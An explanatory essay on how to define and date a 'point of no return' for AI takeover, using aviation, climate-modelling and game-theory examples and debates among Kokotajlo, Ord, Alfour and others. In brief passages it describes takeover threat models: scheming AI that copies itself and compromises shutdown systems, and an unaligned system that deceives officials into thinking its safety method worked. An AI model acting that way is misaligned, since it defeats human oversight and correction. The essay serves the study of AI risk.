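# Defining the point of no return in AI takeover and human disempowerment

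## Why it can be too late before anything visible happens

A point of no return is the moment after which turning back is impossible, even if the consequences come later. The phrase comes from air navigation, and researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use it for the time after which people can no longer prevent an AI takeover of the world or a lasting loss of human influence over it. That time might come years before anyone could see AI systems in charge, in which case anyone who planned for the visible event would act too late.

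### The calculation pilots make

In aviation the term has an exact meaning. SKYbrary's *Point of No Return (PNR)*, an entry in a flight-safety reference, defines it as the point in a flight at which an aircraft no longer has the fuel to get back to the airfield it left. Suppose an aircraft has 8 hours of fuel and flies out at 400 knots into a headwind, which on the way home would carry it along at 500 knots. If the crew turn round after T hours, they have covered 400T nautical miles, and the trip home takes 400T/500 hours. Both legs have to fit into 8 hours:

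T + 400T/500 = 8, so T = 8 × 500 / (400 + 500) = 4.44 hours.

Multiplying the time by the outbound speed gives a distance, here about 1,778 nautical miles. Code7700, a reference site for pilots, gives the formula as a distance.

So the last moment to turn back comes 4 hours and 27 minutes after take-off, more than three and a half hours before the tanks are empty. Nothing on board changes at that moment. A crew that turned back an hour later would fly towards home for two and a half hours with every engine running normally, then run out of fuel 900 nautical miles short.

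The point of no return also depends on what the crew assumes. The glossary of Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, defines it as the farthest position from which an aircraft can get home with a given safety margin of fuel still on board. If the crew in the example keeps one hour of fuel in reserve, it must turn back earlier, after 3.89 hours. SKYbrary adds that planners may assume an engine failure after the turn. If that cut the return speed to 300 knots at the same hourly fuel burn, the crew would have to turn back after 3.43 hours.

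Passing the point of no return on a flight is often harmless, though. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, objects to a scene in the 1954 film *The High and the Mighty* in which a navigator announces it as dramatic news. An airliner in that position just lands somewhere else. The calculation matters most when the destination is remote and there is nowhere to land on the way. Writers who apply the term to AI mean a situation like that, in which a very bad outcome lies ahead and there is no longer any way to avoid it.

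### Takeover, disempowerment and two speeds of loss

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems come to hold decisive power over the world against people's wishes. Most accounts involve misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Many also involve superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in practically every field. Disempowerment is broader and means that people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, whether or not any AI system seizes power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes a 2024 work by Bales that distinguishes three mechanisms: domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Domination is the only one of the three that looks much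 like a conquest.

Even in a sudden loss, where AI systems seize control quickly, usually after a steep rise in their abilities, people may learn of the danger only after their best chance to stop it has gone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very rapid AI progress would bring, explains how this could happen. Such progress is likely to produce AI that can outsmart people, with total cognitive capabilities that dwarf humanity's. Systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world they fully control, and may therefore disempower the people who oversee them. Oversight weakens once a system can misbehave in ways that people fail to notice or understand. By the time anyone finds out that a model has been scheming (working towards hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), it could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant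 to shut it down.

People and institutions can lose control gradually, without any seizure of power, by handing over one consequential decision after another to automated systems that seem more capable, efficient or reliable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an end state in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but have lost the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in control might escape detection until people have already ceded authority. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms that gradual scenarios rely on and judges their forecasts rather unlikely.

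### Kokotajlo's argument of 2020

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo brought the point of no return into discussions of AI timelines in 2020. A former OpenAI employee, he later founded the AI Futures Project and is best known for *AI 2027*. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him in September 2025, describes it as a narrative forecast of a rapid path to superintelligence that could end in takeover by misaligned AI. *AI 2040: Plan A* is his more recent proposal, written with several co-authors, for delaying superintelligence. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, devoted a podcast to it.

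The 2020 argument grew out of conversations about careers. People who wanted to reduce the risk from AI asked how many years they had, since a plan that takes a long time to produce results is a poor choice if AI takes over first. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo replied that they should plan around the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day can come before takeover in the obvious sense, in which AI systems are in firm political control, order people about and monopolize violence. If takeover were twelve years off but the chance of preventing it ended after seven, a ten-year plan would be finished before takeover but three years too late to prevent it.

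Kokotajlo offered three examples of how the point of no return could come before the takeover itself. In one, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent that nobody knows how to align, and keeps it in isolation. Other developers will soon build their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will deploy these unaligned systems, and the only thing strong enough to oppose them will be the first developer's own unaligned system. Kokotajlo regards the outcome as already settled, even if the conquest itself takes years. At this stage, no AI system has done anything hostile, and the containment has worked. The example assumes no late advance in alignment or quick agreement among the developers, either of which would reopen the outcome.

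In another example, no AI system is superhuman. Weak, narrow systems have spread through the economy and started a slow takeoff, a comparatively gradual climb to very powerful AI. Their capabilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. Because the systems make so much money, political opposition defeats any attempt to slow the work down or to keep AI out of positions of power. People who worry about the risk wish they had done more safety research earlier, or had built a political movement while the opposition was still weak. An observer would mostly see growth and profit. The decisive change is that opposition to restraint becomes entrenched, and people may not think to record when that happens.

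In the remaining example, the AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Persuasion tools have wrecked what Kokotajlo calls collective epistemology, the ways in which a society or community works out what is true. Everything has become so politicized and tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously, and the factions with the most money and data hold everyone's attention. Alternatively, the damage is limited to the community of people concerned about AI, which has fallen apart or become worse at finding the truth. The point of no return then comes before any system capable of taking over exists, because society can no longer organize a response when dangerous AI arrives later.

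In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (November 2020), Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, defenses to improve too, and public reasoning to deteriorate somewhat but not massively. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. He thought small losses still mattered, because a society that is worse at solving problems in general will also be worse at noticing and solving this one.

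In that essay, Kokotajlo thought that "halfway-decent" chatbots might become a new kind of persuasion tool, and later experiments support this. Lukasz Olejnik, in a blog post on AI persuasion, describes studies around the 2024 American presidential race and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections in which short conversations with an AI advocate shifted voters' preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. But Kokotajlo expected much of the power to come from data about similar targets, and Olejnik reports that tailoring the message to the individual had limited effect. The systems persuaded mainly with arguments and evidence, and were less persuasive when told to avoid factual claims. These results make the tools more credible than they were in 2020, but shifting voters' preferences is a much smaller effect than ruining public reasoning, and the results don't show that the scenario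 is near.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020) examines world economic growth, a signal that many forecasters were watching. It argues that advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but each after its own delay, so there is no particular reason for the two to coincide. Speeding up the whole economy takes new products, factories and AI cheap enough to replace workers. An unaligned system seeking power might only have to neutralize the people who could stop it, for example by convincing officials that the safety method used on it had worked, when many respected people already believed it had. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run could do that while being far too expensive to transform industry.

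Kokotajlo pointed to European expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. On his reading, non-Western societies had lost most of their chance to change who would dominate the world well over a century before growth accelerated. He warned against relying on the analogy, and allowed that an AI point of no return might equally come at the same time as an economic acceleration or years after it. The precedent therefore supports only the modest conclusion that normal growth figures are not evidence that there is still time.

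The same essay places the likely point of no return well before any physical attack. It could come when an unaligned system is deployed, when its training ends, or years earlier, when weaker systems send events off course. Kokotajlo wrote that people might lose influence gradually over several years rather than on a single day, and that this might already have begun.

### Ord and the time of action

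Kokotajlo quoted the philosopher Toby Ord making basically the same point about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, March 2020), Ord explained his estimate of a one in six chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its potential intact. He counted extinction and irrevocable collapse as failures, but also climate change whose worst effects are still to come and that nobody can now avert. He therefore said that "we should focus on the time of action", when people can still do something.

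Ord illustrates the critical time with an asteroid, an example Kokotajlo's post leaves out. The critical time is the last moment at which somebody could have launched a program to deflect it, or started storing food early enough to have sufficient stocks. These two responses may have different deadlines. Ord also defines the existential catastrophe as happening at the critical time, when humanity loses its potential, rather than when people die. His one-in-six estimate for this century therefore includes futures in which everyone is still alive at the end of the century but the disaster is already unavoidable.

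Ord counts AI in the same way. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then stays in control of its future at 80%. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives his 10% risk from AI. That figure is the chance that humanity loses control of its future, whatever follows from that loss and however long it takes.

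### What a definition has to settle

Ord and Kokotajlo both focus on when people lose the ability to change the outcome, but Ord means humanity, while Kokotajlo means the people trying to reduce AI risk. That small group could lose its influence while a government kept the power to act. A definition therefore has to state who loses the ability. Critics of Kokotajlo's 2020 post have also asked whether the date of the point of no return is a fact about the world or depends on who is planning and with what means.

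A definition of the point of no return also has to state which ability is lost. Preventing a takeover and preventing disempowerment are different tasks, and a society might succeed at only one. The cause matters too. In a later edit to *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo distinguished points of no return caused by AI from those that a nuclear war or a pandemic might cause, and advised people choosing a career to consider both. He required only a significant reduction in influence, not a total loss, which leaves open how large a reduction counts as significant.

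*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or a temporary interruption of control does not qualify. Policy documents are less consistent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which compares definitions of "loss of control", quotes one that specifies "no clear path to regaining control". It also quotes an international statement by AI experts that mentions catastrophic risks and systems outside anyone's control but sets no condition about recovery. A loss of control that people could reverse after a year might meet the second definition but not the first.

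Finally, the point of no return may be hard to identify. A pilot can calculate it before take-off from a fuel load and two speeds, but for AI there is no agreed quantity to use in place of fuel. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods like time-series forecasting or long-running studies might eventually detect disempowerment before its worst effects, but only as researchers clarify what they are trying to measure.

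## Stating whose ability is lost, over what, and at what odds

Anyone calculating a point of no return must first choose four things: a group of people, an outcome the group wants to avoid, the actions it may take, and the chance of success that counts as good enough. In aviation, custom settles most of these choices, and the fuel reserve takes the place of an explicit chance of success. AI has no such custom, so two people who expect exactly the same events can still give dates years apart because they have different groups or actions in mind.

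Kokotajlo's 2020 post named a group and an outcome but didn't list the actions open to that group. A reviewer objected to this omission.

### The falling ball

A reviewer raised the objection in a yearly review of older posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. The reviewer accepted the post's main argument but complained that it treated the point of no return as a fact about the world rather than a feature of somebody's plan. The reviewer called this the mind projection fallacy, mistaking a feature of one's own reasoning for a feature of its subject.

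The reviewer's illustration was a falling ball, and it is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose someone drops a 1 kg ball from a height of 78.4 meters. Ignoring air resistance, it falls 4.9t² meters in t seconds, so it lands after 4 seconds. Its speed after t seconds is 9.8t meters per second. Now suppose the people below have a net that holds a ball moving at up to 19.6 meters per second:

9.8t = 19.6, so t = 2 seconds.

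After 2 seconds the ball is still 58.8 meters up, but it is already too fast for the net. A stronger net, good for 29.4 meters per second, puts the point at 3 seconds. A net that holds 39.2 meters per second works all the way to the ground, and then there is no point of no return before the landing itself. (The reviewer gave the net's limit as a force. A limit on speed is what makes the arithmetic work, since gravity pulls on the ball equally hard throughout.)

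The ball falls the same way in all three cases. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to catch it without knowing about the net. The reviewer added that it would be odd to treat that point as given and use it to decide how strong a net to buy, since the point depends on the net.

That is right about a single date, but the buyer can work out a date for each net in the shop and see that the stronger one gives an extra second. A planner who is deciding which abilities to build can likewise ask how much later the point of no return would come with each of them.

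The reviewer also thought there is probably no identifiable point of no return, because influence over real events is so complicated. On this view, anyone who is pessimistic about AI should think that most of the loss has already happened, some of it when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. The reviewer argued that a future historian could record the date of a takeover, because it would be a physical event, but could not date the point of no return without further assumptions.

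### What survives of the exchange

Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this but denied having made the mistake. He replied that the post had defined the point relative to a "we", meaning a group or even one person whose present influence could shrink drastically. Another participant made the same defense, noting that the post's first sentence already describes the point in terms of what people can or cannot do. Kokotajlo offered to label the idea a "clarifying toy model" if the post got further in the review, though he didn't think the change would improve it much, since he believed most readers already understood.

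His most useful reply, about Wiener and the Greeks, was that he had meant to measure loss of influence against the influence people have now, so the claim that most of it is already gone is "false by definition". People may have had far more influence five years ago, but the point of no return is when most of what remains is lost.

Measuring the loss from present ability excludes the ancient Greeks, and it suits someone choosing a career, because nobody can choose what to do in 1960. But the date of the point of no return then depends on when someone calculates it. Suppose a group can raise the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points today, and defines the point of no return as when that figure falls below half, or 10 points. Three years later the figure is 8, so the point has passed. A newcomer to the group who starts measuring that year sets the threshold at half of 8, or 4, and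 concludes that the point is still ahead, although both are looking at the same world. Forecasts made in different years therefore can't be compared unless each states when it was calculated.

I think the reviewer is right that the post left out the net, which a reader would have had to supply to use the idea. However, a date can depend on a plan and still be a matter of fact. Nobody can catch the ball at 2.5 seconds with the weaker net, whatever they believe about it. Similarly, if an AI laboratory can delete a system only while every copy is on its own servers, when it loses that ability is a fact, even if people disagree about the date.

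Another comment in the exchange shows why the list of actions needs limits. If "could" covers anything physically possible, there is basically no point of no return, because somebody could always type in the code of a safe superintelligence, even though nobody knows what that code is. A usable list can include only actions that the group knows how to carry out or could realistically learn in time.

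### The definition

Let A be the set of plans open to the group, and let p be the chance of success that counts as enough. Suppose that the group carries on as it is until time t and only then does something new. Then:

V(t) = the highest chance of avoiding the outcome, over all plans in A that start at time t.

Point of no return = the last time t at which V(t) ≥ p.

With the weaker net, V is 1 for the first 2 seconds and 0 afterwards, so any p above zero gives the same answer. Real cases are rarely so tidy. V might slide from 80% to 20% over ten years, and then the date depends heavily on p. (How steep the slide is likely to be for AI is a separate matter.)

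Each of the four choices moves the date in a predictable direction. A longer list of plans can raise V but not lower it, so it can only make the point later. Adding people to the group has the same effect, provided that they can coordinate and the newcomers bring plans of their own. A higher p can only make the point earlier. A broader outcome does the same, because avoiding both takeover and gradual disempowerment is harder than avoiding takeover alone. A surprisingly late date may therefore result from assuming a large group, generous powers, a narrow outcome or low odds.

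Applying the definition requires judgment, because V is a probability that somebody has to estimate. Two forecasters who agree on all four choices can still differ about how often a safety method works or how quickly a government moves. That is an ordinary disagreement about evidence, unlike one that arises because the forecasters are answering different questions.

A group's influence is V minus the chance of avoiding the outcome if the group does nothing new. If that default chance is 96% and the group's best plan would raise it to 97%, the group has one percentage point of influence and can relax. It has the same influence if its best plan would raise the chance from 4% to 5%, but then the situation is desperate. Low influence is bad news only when the default chance is low. Kokotajlo's wording, which places the point of no return where people lose the ability to reduce AI risk significantly,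 covers both cases. Taken literally, it implies that solving the whole problem would bring on the point of no return, because no risk would be left to reduce.

A group can also have a lot of influence after its point of no return. Suppose p is 50%, the chance of avoiding the outcome is 5% by default, and the best plan would raise that chance to 40%. The group is past the point because 40% is below p, but it can still make the outcome far less likely. It should keep working, because the point only marks when its best odds fall below a standard that somebody chose.

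### Why the chance can go up again

It is natural to picture V as a fuel gauge that only goes down. It can rise, though, mainly because people learn.

Suppose a laboratory has two safety methods and knows that exactly one of them works, but not which. It has time to apply only one. If it picks now, it has a 50% chance of choosing the one that works. A year-long experiment would show which one works, but there is a 20% chance that the laboratory loses control of its system in the meantime. If it waits for the result before acting, its chance of success is therefore 80%. Since waiting is an allowed plan, V is 80% at the start. A year later, V is 100% if the laboratory still has control and 0% if it doesn't.

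The average over those two cases is still 80%, so delay hasn't improved the odds, but four times out of five the news is good and V rises. A planner who forgot to list "wait and see" would have started from 50% and would find V rising even on average. In general, nobody should expect V to rise if the list already contains every way of waiting, learning and responding, though it may rise through good luck. V can rise quite predictably if the list leaves out methods that people will invent later. Most lists of what can be done about AI probably leave some out, since nobody can list a technique that doesn't exist yet.

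This is why the definition refers to the last time at which V is high enough. Suppose p is 50%, and V is 60% in 2028, 40% in 2029 after an unhelpful election, 55% in 2030 after a technical advance, and 30% from 2031 on. V first falls below p in 2029, but that year is not the point of no return, because V rises above p again in 2030. This problem can also arise in practice. A commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return*, another LessWrong post, observed that the political will to turn AI systems off can disappear and come back, and asked in what sense its absence could mark a point of no return.

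The first time V falls below the level is easier to identify than the time after which it stays below it. A group with reasonably good estimates can tell that V is below the level today, but to know that the shortfall is final, it must also forecast that V will never recover. Someone who needs an alarm may therefore prefer to use the first time and accept false alarms.

### Two climate calculations

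Climate researchers have computed dates of this kind. They had a quantity everyone can measure, a body of tested models, and policies simple enough to express as a curve, all of which AI forecasters lack. AI forecasters can still use the method, though not the numbers, and can learn from how far a date moves when someone changes an assumption.

van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, started from viability theory, a branch of mathematics about keeping a system within set limits. They called the climate viable if the temperature had at least a chosen probability of staying below a threshold. They then took a collection of policies for cutting greenhouse gases. In one version of their definition, the point of no return is the first year in which even the most drastic policy leaves the climate non-viable in 2100. In the other, the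 climate is allowed to be non-viable for a set number of years, and the point comes when even the most drastic policy would overrun that allowance. Apart from using the first failing year instead of the last successful one, this is the definition above.

They first tried it on a very simple model of the Earth's heat balance, under a middling pathway for greenhouse gases. With no time allowed above the threshold, the point of no return came in 2071. Allowing 20 years moved it to 2088, and allowing 50 years moved it to 2116. Changing the required probability while keeping the allowance at 20 years had an even larger effect, with the date falling in 2127 at 80%, 2088 at 90% and 2058 at 99%.

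The team then turned to PlaSim, a model of the atmosphere from the University of Hamburg with roughly 100,000 variables. Running it for every possible policy would take far too long, so they used 200 runs in which carbon dioxide suddenly doubled to work out how temperature would respond to any other carbon dioxide path. They required a 90% chance of avoiding warming of more than 2 °C in 2100.

The answer depended on what governments could control. If they could directly lower the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, the point of no return came around 2050. If they could only cut emissions, by about 4% a year, it came in 2022, 2026 or 2029, depending on the pathway the world was following beforehand. The target and the odds were the same in both cases. The dates differ by about 30 years because concentrations keep rising for a while after emissions start to fall. The second calculation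 also scaled down PlaSim's warming, because the model overestimates it. That correction alone should have made the point later, so the lag may account for more than 30 years.

The required probability hardly mattered in PlaSim, unlike in the simple model. With concentrations under direct control, raising it from 80% to 99% moved the point of no return only from 2057 to 2051. This is probably because PlaSim's simulated temperatures for a given year lie close together, while the team deliberately put a lot of noise into the simple model. If so, the choice of odds matters most where the future is most uncertain, which makes it hard to give a single date for AI.

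On the curve for the lowest of the standard pathways, V rises with delay because starting the policy later can lead to less warming. Emissions on that pathway already fall very fast, so a government that switches to cuts of 4% a year would be cutting more slowly than before. V would not rise with delay if the calculation had included staying on the existing path among the policies it compared.

van Zalinge and colleagues warned against attaching much importance to their exact years, since PlaSim is highly idealized. The follow-up, by Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, replaced it with a compact model fitted to simulations from dozens of climate models. They treated each model's result as an equally likely future and added random variation to match the spread. This gave them a probability of meeting a temperature target for every policy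 and every starting year.

In their set-up, emissions grow by 1% a year until governments act. The non-fossil share of energy then rises from 14% by a fixed amount each year. A moderate policy adds 2 percentage points a year and reaches 100% in 43 years, while a fast one adds 5 points and takes about 17. As an outer limit, they also considered replacing all fossil energy overnight. Under the moderate policy, the point of no return for a 67% chance of staying within 2 °C is 2035. The table shows how that date changes when only one assumption is changed.

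| Change to the base case | Point of no return |
|---|---|
| None (2 °C, 67% chance, moderate policy) | 2035 |
| Accept a 50% chance | 2040 |
| Require a 90% chance | 2026 |
| Require a 95% chance | 2022 |
| Aim for 1.5 °C | 2018 |
| Adopt the fast policy | 2045 |
| Replace all fossil energy at once | 2051 |
| Also remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air | 2042 |

The earliest and latest dates are 33 years apart, though both assume the same climate. On the study's assumptions, it is now too late to have a 90% chance of staying under 2 °C with the moderate policy, but acting by 2035 would still give a 67% chance.

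Small details in how the outcome is defined also matter. Governments measure warming from a "pre-industrial" baseline, which might mean the late nineteenth century or the eighteenth. The earlier baseline adds 0.13 °C to the warming so far. For the moderate policy and a 50% chance of staying under 1.5 °C, that alone moves the point of no return from 2022 to 2016. Definitions of AI takeover contain vaguer words than "pre-industrial", and those words probably matter at least as much.

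Aengenheyster and colleagues also varied the physical parameters in their model slightly. Changing the most influential one, which scales the warming effect of carbon dioxide, moved the date by at most eight years in the cases they report. Going from a 67% to a 95% chance moved it by 13 years. In this model, the choice of odds therefore affects the date more than a modest error in the physics does. They ask for scientific and political debate about which threshold and probability are right, since no simulation can settle that.

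With the random variation switched off, the same model gives a single date of 2038 for 2 °C and the moderate policy. This date falls between the table's dates for a 50% and a 67% chance, although it looks more certain than either. A government that took it as a deadline would therefore be accepting odds not much better than even, without having been told so.

The last three rows of the table bear on the argument about nets. Replacing all fossil energy overnight is physically possible in the study's sense, but no government could do it, and including it delays the point of no return by 16 years. Large-scale removal of carbon dioxide adds seven years, though according to the study it may become less effective over time. Anybody can postpone a point of no return on paper by adding optimistic entries to the list of actions. It is harder to decide whether the list should include a policy that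 governments could adopt but won't. The study leaves that question open by reporting several policies side by side.

Some chance of success remains after the point of no return. A moderate policy that starts in 2040, five years too late by the 67% standard, has a 47% chance of keeping warming under 2 °C, but only a 2% chance of keeping it under 1.5 °C.

### One AI system and three dates

Both climate studies treat the world's governments as a single actor with one set of policies. The choice of group is likely to matter more for AI, because those who worry about a system, those who build it and those who can outlaw it are often different people.

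Suppose a laboratory will start training a powerful AI system on April 1, 2030, and release it to customers on January 1, 2031. By July 1, 2032, copies will be running in countries that the laboratory's home government can't reach. If nobody does anything new, the chance of avoiding a takeover by this system is 60%, and everyone agrees that 80% would be enough.

The laboratory can delete the system and train a safer one. While all the copies are on its own servers, doing so gives a 95% chance of avoiding a takeover. After the release, customers also have copies, and the chance drops to 65%.

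The government can order every operator in its territory to shut the system down. It can still do this after the release, with a 90% chance of success until copies spread abroad and a 70% chance after that.

A researcher outside the laboratory has no authority over anyone. In nine months she can develop a test that detects hidden goals, and the laboratory will use it if it is ready when training starts. The odds are 82% if she finishes in time. If she finishes late, her work still helps a little, and the odds are 62%.

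| Who is asking | Best chance before the date | Best chance after it | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 82% | 62% | End of June 2029 |
| Laboratory | 95% | 65% | End of December 2030 |
| Government | 90% | 70% | End of June 2032 |

The three dates span three years, although everyone has the same forecast and fears the same outcome. The researcher's date falls nine months before the system begins training. She would start far too late if she planned around the government's date, and the government might conclude from hers that nothing could be done when it still had three years to act.

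Changing the required chance affects the three dates differently. At 85%, the researcher has no point of no return, because she could never have reached that level by herself. At 70%, the government has none within the period, because its late and weaker response is still good enough. The laboratory's date doesn't change in either case.

Changing the outcome can also mean that there is no point of no return. Suppose the worry is gradual disempowerment through all the AI systems on the market. Deleting one of them might give the laboratory only a 55% chance of avoiding that outcome, whenever it acts, so it could never have reached 80% alone.

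The researcher's date also depends on whom she can persuade. Say she has a 70% chance of convincing the government to order a shutdown, and it takes six months to get the order. If she succeeds, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 90%, and if she fails it stays at 60%:

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%.

That is just enough to move her point of no return from the end of June 2029 to the end of December 2031. If her chance of convincing the government were 60%, the total would be 78%, and her point of no return would still be the end of June 2029.

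## Separating what people cannot do from what they will not do

The researcher in the last example needs a government that is both able and willing to order a shutdown, and it could lose either the ability or the will. In *AI timelines and points of no return*, Gabriel Alfour calls these losses the hard and soft points of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn them off but no longer want to, for instance because the economy, the armed forces or people's romantic lives are too bound up with them. Alfour co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture and advises ControlAI, a policy nonprofit, according to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him.

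Alfour believes that the soft point is quite likely to come first and is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one. It might come first because an AI system has to defeat everyone who controls its servers and electricity to resist a shutdown, while even a fairly weak system can be too useful to give up. It is much less clear that the soft point is as irrecoverable, because people do change their minds.

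Both points fit the definition in the previous section if the group consists of people who must persuade a government. Say that a shutdown order gives a 90% chance of avoiding takeover, that without one the chance is 10%, and that w is the group's chance of getting the order:

V = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w.

If 50% is good enough, the group needs w to be at least 0.5. The soft point comes when w permanently falls below 0.5. The hard point comes when the order stops working, so that the 90% drops to 10% and persuasion no longer makes a difference.

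This helps answer the question the climate studies left open, whether the list of actions should include policies that governments could adopt but won't. A government should include them when it works out its own date for the point of no return, because it can choose to adopt them. A campaigner can only try to persuade the government, and so should list that attempt instead of the policies, with a realistic estimate of its chance of success.

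### What a unanimous humanity could not stop

An older definition isolates the hard point more strictly. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) called an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change. This has to hold even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that the change should stop. Steering the change in another direction doesn't count as stopping it.

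A system isn't prepotent if a unanimous humanity could stop it, however unlikely unanimity may be. The test therefore leaves out political disagreement about whether to stop the system.

Unlike Alfour's hard point, prepotence doesn't require a system to resist anyone. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that kills a large animal, not by being more intelligent but by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Their definition also concerns a system's effects rather than whether people can turn it off. If machines had already made the atmosphere unbreathable, turning them off would come too late.

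Critch and Krueger list several abilities that might make AI prepotent, including doing science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, and copying itself and using up resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. They also list manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, which shows how a soft point can lead to a hard one. If an AI system persuades a country to hand over its power grid, the country may be unable to get the grid back after changing its mind.

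A system can also become prepotent after people have deployed it, and Critch and Krueger then date the loss from that moment. In their ordering, a deployed technology first becomes transformative, when people may still be able to reverse its effects, then prepotent, when they can at best channel them, and then unsurvivable, when they can no longer prevent human extinction. People might therefore lose the ability to stop AI but still be able to prevent their own extinction.

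Critch and Krueger also mention, but set aside, the case in which humanity dies out even though it could have prevented this at every moment until the very end. Extinction in that case has no hard point, so an observer who watched only for the loss of the ability to prevent it would never raise the alarm.

People can also lose an ability without an AI system taking it from them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, can't recall the copies. Khawam (2026) says in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control when they publish the weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

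### A low ebb or a permanent loss

The main objection to the soft point, mentioned in the previous section, is that political will comes and goes. Alfour answered that he had explained himself badly. He meant a situation in which institutions are so captive that "there's not really any independent will to govern left anymore", not just one in which nobody wants to regulate AI right now.

That answer keeps the idea of a soft point but changes its definition. Under the original wording, people pass the soft point when they stop wanting to turn AI off, which leaves open whether they might want to again. Under the revised wording, they pass it only when they can't come to want it again, or when their wanting it would no longer affect what governments do. This makes the soft point irreversible by definition. But it also makes it harder to defend the claim that the soft point comes first, because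 heavy reliance on AI doesn't by itself show that institutions can no longer decide against it.

Alfour thinks some of this capacity has already gone. He writes that in the past, a single G20 country could conceivably have made banning superintelligence a priority, or a Western country could have led a collective fight against the big technology companies. He now finds that combination of acting alone and leading others inconceivable. The commenter who had raised the objection disagreed. China's leader, the commenter suggested, might decide that superintelligence had to be stopped and threaten nuclear war to force negotiations. Mass unemployment might also bring opponents of AI to power through elections, though four years between elections could be too long. The commenter admitted that none of these scenarios was pleasant or sure to work. They show that action by one country is conceivable,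 but a planner needs it to be reasonably likely.

A long period without regulation could mean that political will is temporarily low or permanently lost. Observers can learn more from how officials respond to shocks. If will is only temporarily low, a frightening incident or an election should revive it for a while, and officials should sometimes impose real costs on AI companies. If it is permanently lost, officials will respond to shocks with hearings and speeches but won't impose such costs, and each response will probably be weaker than the last.

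Officials' sources of information also matter. A legislature that learned about the risks only from AI companies or AI systems might keep all its formal powers and still be unable to judge those risks independently.

It is easier to show that people still have the will to act against the industry than to show that they have lost it. A single decision against it that requires sacrifice shows that the will has survived up to that date, but ten years of inaction wouldn't prove that it had gone.

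### Stopping only if others stop

In a separate discussion, Alfour suggested that people arguing about whether there is still slack, or room to act, should specify whether they mean that there is little of it, that humanity is unwilling to use it, or that humanity is unable to use it. But humanity has no single will. Companies and governments make the decisions, and each may be able to stop only if the others do.

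By its own account on June 4, 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, favors slowing AI down but can't bring that about alone. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the company as saying that a slowdown, if it could be done effectively, would "likely be a good thing". Without global coordination, however, companies and governments will have to make safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure.

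A small model shows how "humanity could stop" and "no one can stop" can both be true. Suppose five developers each value a joint stop at 10, carrying on at 4, and stopping while any other developer carries on at 0. A developer that thinks the others will all stop with probability q expects 10q from stopping and 4 from carrying on, so it stops if q is above 0.4. Nobody stops if all five put q at 0.3, and everybody stops if all five put it at 0.5. Their abilities and preferences are the same in both cases. They could stop together in either case, but in the first, none of them can achieve anything by stopping alone.

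More trust isn't always enough. Suppose a developer that carries on while all the others stop gets 12, because it has no competitors. Its expected payoff from carrying on is then 12q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 8q, which is always more than the 10q it expects from stopping, so it will carry on even if it is certain the others will stop. A penalty of 3 for carrying on reduces the payoff from carrying on to 1 + 8q, which makes stopping the better choice when q is above 0.5. In this version, the developers need inspections and sanctions as well as confidence in each other.

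Much of the argument about international agreements is about which version is closer to the truth. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls AI development "a race to suicide". It argues that leaders who understood this would sincerely keep to a treaty and help enforce it, and that even a leader who disagreed would hesitate to defy the rest. If that is right, the prize of 12 is an illusion. But a government that expects to control what it builds will see the prize as real, and someone will have to convince it otherwise or threaten it with a penalty.

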